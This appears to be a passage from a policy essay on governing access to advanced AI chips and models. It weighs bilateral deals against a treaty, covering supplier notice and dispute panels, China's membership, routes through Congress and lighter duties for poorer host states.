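Allies began seeking special status within days. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said that G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models at their summit in France that month. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on the idea with other leaders and the heads of AI companies. Such a scheme might restore access faster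 than a treaty would, but if Washington chose the partners, it could also remove them.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries worried about losing access may turn to Chinese AI. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of satellite navigation. Europe, though a US ally, paid for its own system, Galileo, because Washington could have denied it GPS in a crisis. They conclude that assurances from a state with such control are never fully credible. A treaty would not remove that doubt, but it could increase the consequences for a government that ordered a cutoff.

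### What a supplier could promise

The US government does not make chips and cannot easily guarantee deliveries. When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides which customers to serve first. Washington could, however, promise how it will use its power to block a sale:

> A supplier party shall decide license applications for certified data centers within 60 days, and shall refuse them only on the grounds in Annex D. It shall give 180 days' notice before ending supply. In an emergency it may suspend supply at once for up to 30 days, after giving the host its reasons in confidence. It shall not disable chips already installed, or withhold the software needed to run them safely, unless a panel has found a serious breach.

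The United States could have issued the June order under an emergency clause like this one and withdrawn it within the time limit. The clause would have changed less than hosts might hope, but it would have required the United States to explain the order to partner governments and make a decision by a fixed date. A host could also ask for the right to reopen the terms if a neighbor gets better ones, as the UAE can under its nuclear agreement. With that right, Saudi Arabia could have reopened its terms after Qatar received approval for 300,000 chips.

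If the host disputed the grounds for a cutoff, a panel of three experts with security clearances could examine the evidence in private and report within 60 days. The United States could withhold new chips in the meantime, since diverted chips are hard to recover. If the panel found no breach, the United States would have to resume licensing. If it did not, the host could suspend a promise of similar value, such as the UAE's commitment to match its data centers with investment in the United States. The host should still have to guard its chips, because stolen model weights would be just as dangerous during a trade dispute.

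The United States would probably resist outside review. In 2022 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that national security did not justify US tariffs on steel and aluminum, and the United States replied that such matters were not for the panel to judge. The United States might accept a panel that can establish whether chips are missing, but not one that can overrule its assessment of the security risk. The more limited panel would help a host accused because of a miscount, though not a host that lost its supply because relations between Washington and Beijing had changed.

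### Separate deals or a common treaty

Separate deals with host states can be negotiated faster than a treaty. The United States agreed to the outline of its deal with the United Arab Emirates during a presidential visit. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took about thirteen years after its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections. Even if a chip treaty took only three years to negotiate, the computing used in leading training runs would grow about 64-fold in that time at the recent pace. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a registry run by six companies could start before any country ratifies the treaty.

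Separate deals also let governments keep the terms secret and fit them to each country. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended developing secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in computing power. Neither country would likely accept such a limit in a treaty that presented its members as equals. Secrecy is a weaker argument for separate deals, since governments could publish a treaty's security standard and classify the site plans, as in START I.

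Washington's strongest reason to keep negotiating separately is leverage. It has obtained investment, cooperation against Iran and a possible change in G42's ownership by deciding country by country who gets chips. It would lose much of that leverage under a treaty with fixed grounds for refusal. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* says the Emirati and Saudi partnerships could be prototypes for later ones, but only with effective governance and continued American leverage.

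That leverage may not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing gray market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If so, the United States could get better terms from hosts now than after Chinese chips improve. But anyone who expects the American lead to last has less reason to trade it for a treaty.

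A treaty would give host states equal terms, which matter most to those with little to offer in return. Malaysia promised to align with American export controls, and BIS still included it on its list of diversion risks, while the UAE obtained license-free access for its ministries. Washington can reasonably treat countries differently when their risks differ, but a treaty would have to set out the criteria so that a government that did not meet them knew what to change.

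A treaty would make host-state duties only modestly more durable. BIS withdrew the Diffusion Framework after four months, and a treaty would be harder to abandon after an election, but a government can still leave most treaties after giving notice. A year's notice would help the operator of a data center that takes years to pay off, but it would not be enough for the lenders.

A treaty could also keep hosts from offering weaker checks to attract data centers. Belfield argues that states with strict rules would not want to supply chips to a compute haven that undercut them. But as long as the United States dominates supply, it can set a common minimum by itself, as BIS did in November 2026 when it applied the same limit on Chinese customers to data centers in every foreign country. The case for a treaty becomes much stronger once hosts can choose between suppliers, because each supplier could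 then win sales by requiring weaker checks.

Governments could combine the two forms by agreeing on common rules for security, customer identification and disclosure of owners, and leaving chip numbers, investment and any American shareholding to separate deals. Hosts would then know the minimum they had to meet, but the United States could still add a demand like the G42 clause.

### China as outsider or member

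Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, given the hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. He argues that his agreement would still treat China better than current policy does, because it would offer a way to loosen the controls in return for verified assurances. China would have to accept inspectors and trust the United States to keep its commitments.

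O'Keefe warns that his plan would be seriously weakened if China succeeded in building its own chip industry and stayed out of the agreement. A host that disliked the rules could then buy from Huawei. Bringing China in as a supplier would prevent this, because Chinese exporters would have to require the same guards and customer checks.

China's membership could also appeal to hosts because rules on notice and disputes would protect them better if both Washington and Beijing had accepted those rules. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could also restrict its companies' future models, so switching suppliers only replaces one dependence with another.

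The United States and China are unlikely to agree on chip access for Chinese companies, which many of the American controls are meant to restrict. They might agree on duties that do not depend on settling that issue, such as securing large data centers and denying chips to terrorists. Tech Policy Press describes a planned US-Chinese dialogue on AI governance as an "off-ramp" from their conflict over models. Even a successful dialogue could leave the UAE with its main problem, which is that it needs Washington's approval for its chips.

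### Getting a treaty through Congress

The US Senate has refused to approve arms-control treaties before, including the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. A chip treaty would face objections from senators who want tighter controls on China and from companies that oppose domestic security rules.

Congress could instead pass a law modeled on Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. It would list what a host must guarantee and let the president conclude binding agreements, which Congress could review before they took effect. This would be easier than winning a two-thirds vote in the Senate for each agreement. Congress would probably still require export licenses for individual shipments, as it does for reactors, so hosts would gain little unless the law limited the grounds for refusing a license.

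Some members of Congress may want to restrain the executive. Six days after the Anthropic order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter to Lutnick that called the order an apparently significant new use of export control powers. But a later Congress could override the agreement in American law, and the host would then have a claim under international law but would not get the chips.

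### Lighter duties for poorer hosts

A treaty could phase in duties according to how much computing power a country hosts, instead of giving poorer countries later deadlines as the Montreal Protocol did. A country with a few hundred chips might only have to list them and report transfers. At 10,000 H100 equivalents it would also need a national authority to collect customer reports, and at 100,000 it would have to accept regular inspections and the full security standard.

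Scher and Thiergart's work suggests a danger in this approach, which is that developers could combine clusters of around 5,000 chips for a large training run as they get better at training one model across many sites. Even the smallest hosts would therefore need to join the registry from the start, and the agency would have to count linked sites as one.

Poorer members would need money for inspectors and databases, and O'Keefe notes that arms-control bodies have persistently struggled for funds. A levy on chip sales could help. At $40,000 a chip, a 1 percent levy on Qatar's 300,000 chips would raise about $120 million.

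Many poor countries would benefit more from using AI than from hosting it, so the reserved computing capacity O'Keefe describes may be worth more to them than chips. He wants any such benefit to be one that a recipient cannot keep after breaking the agreement. Remote access meets that condition because the supplier can switch it off. After June 2026, a government that relies on remote access would want the same protections as a chip importer, including notice of a cutoff, stated grounds for it and a panel to hear its complaint.
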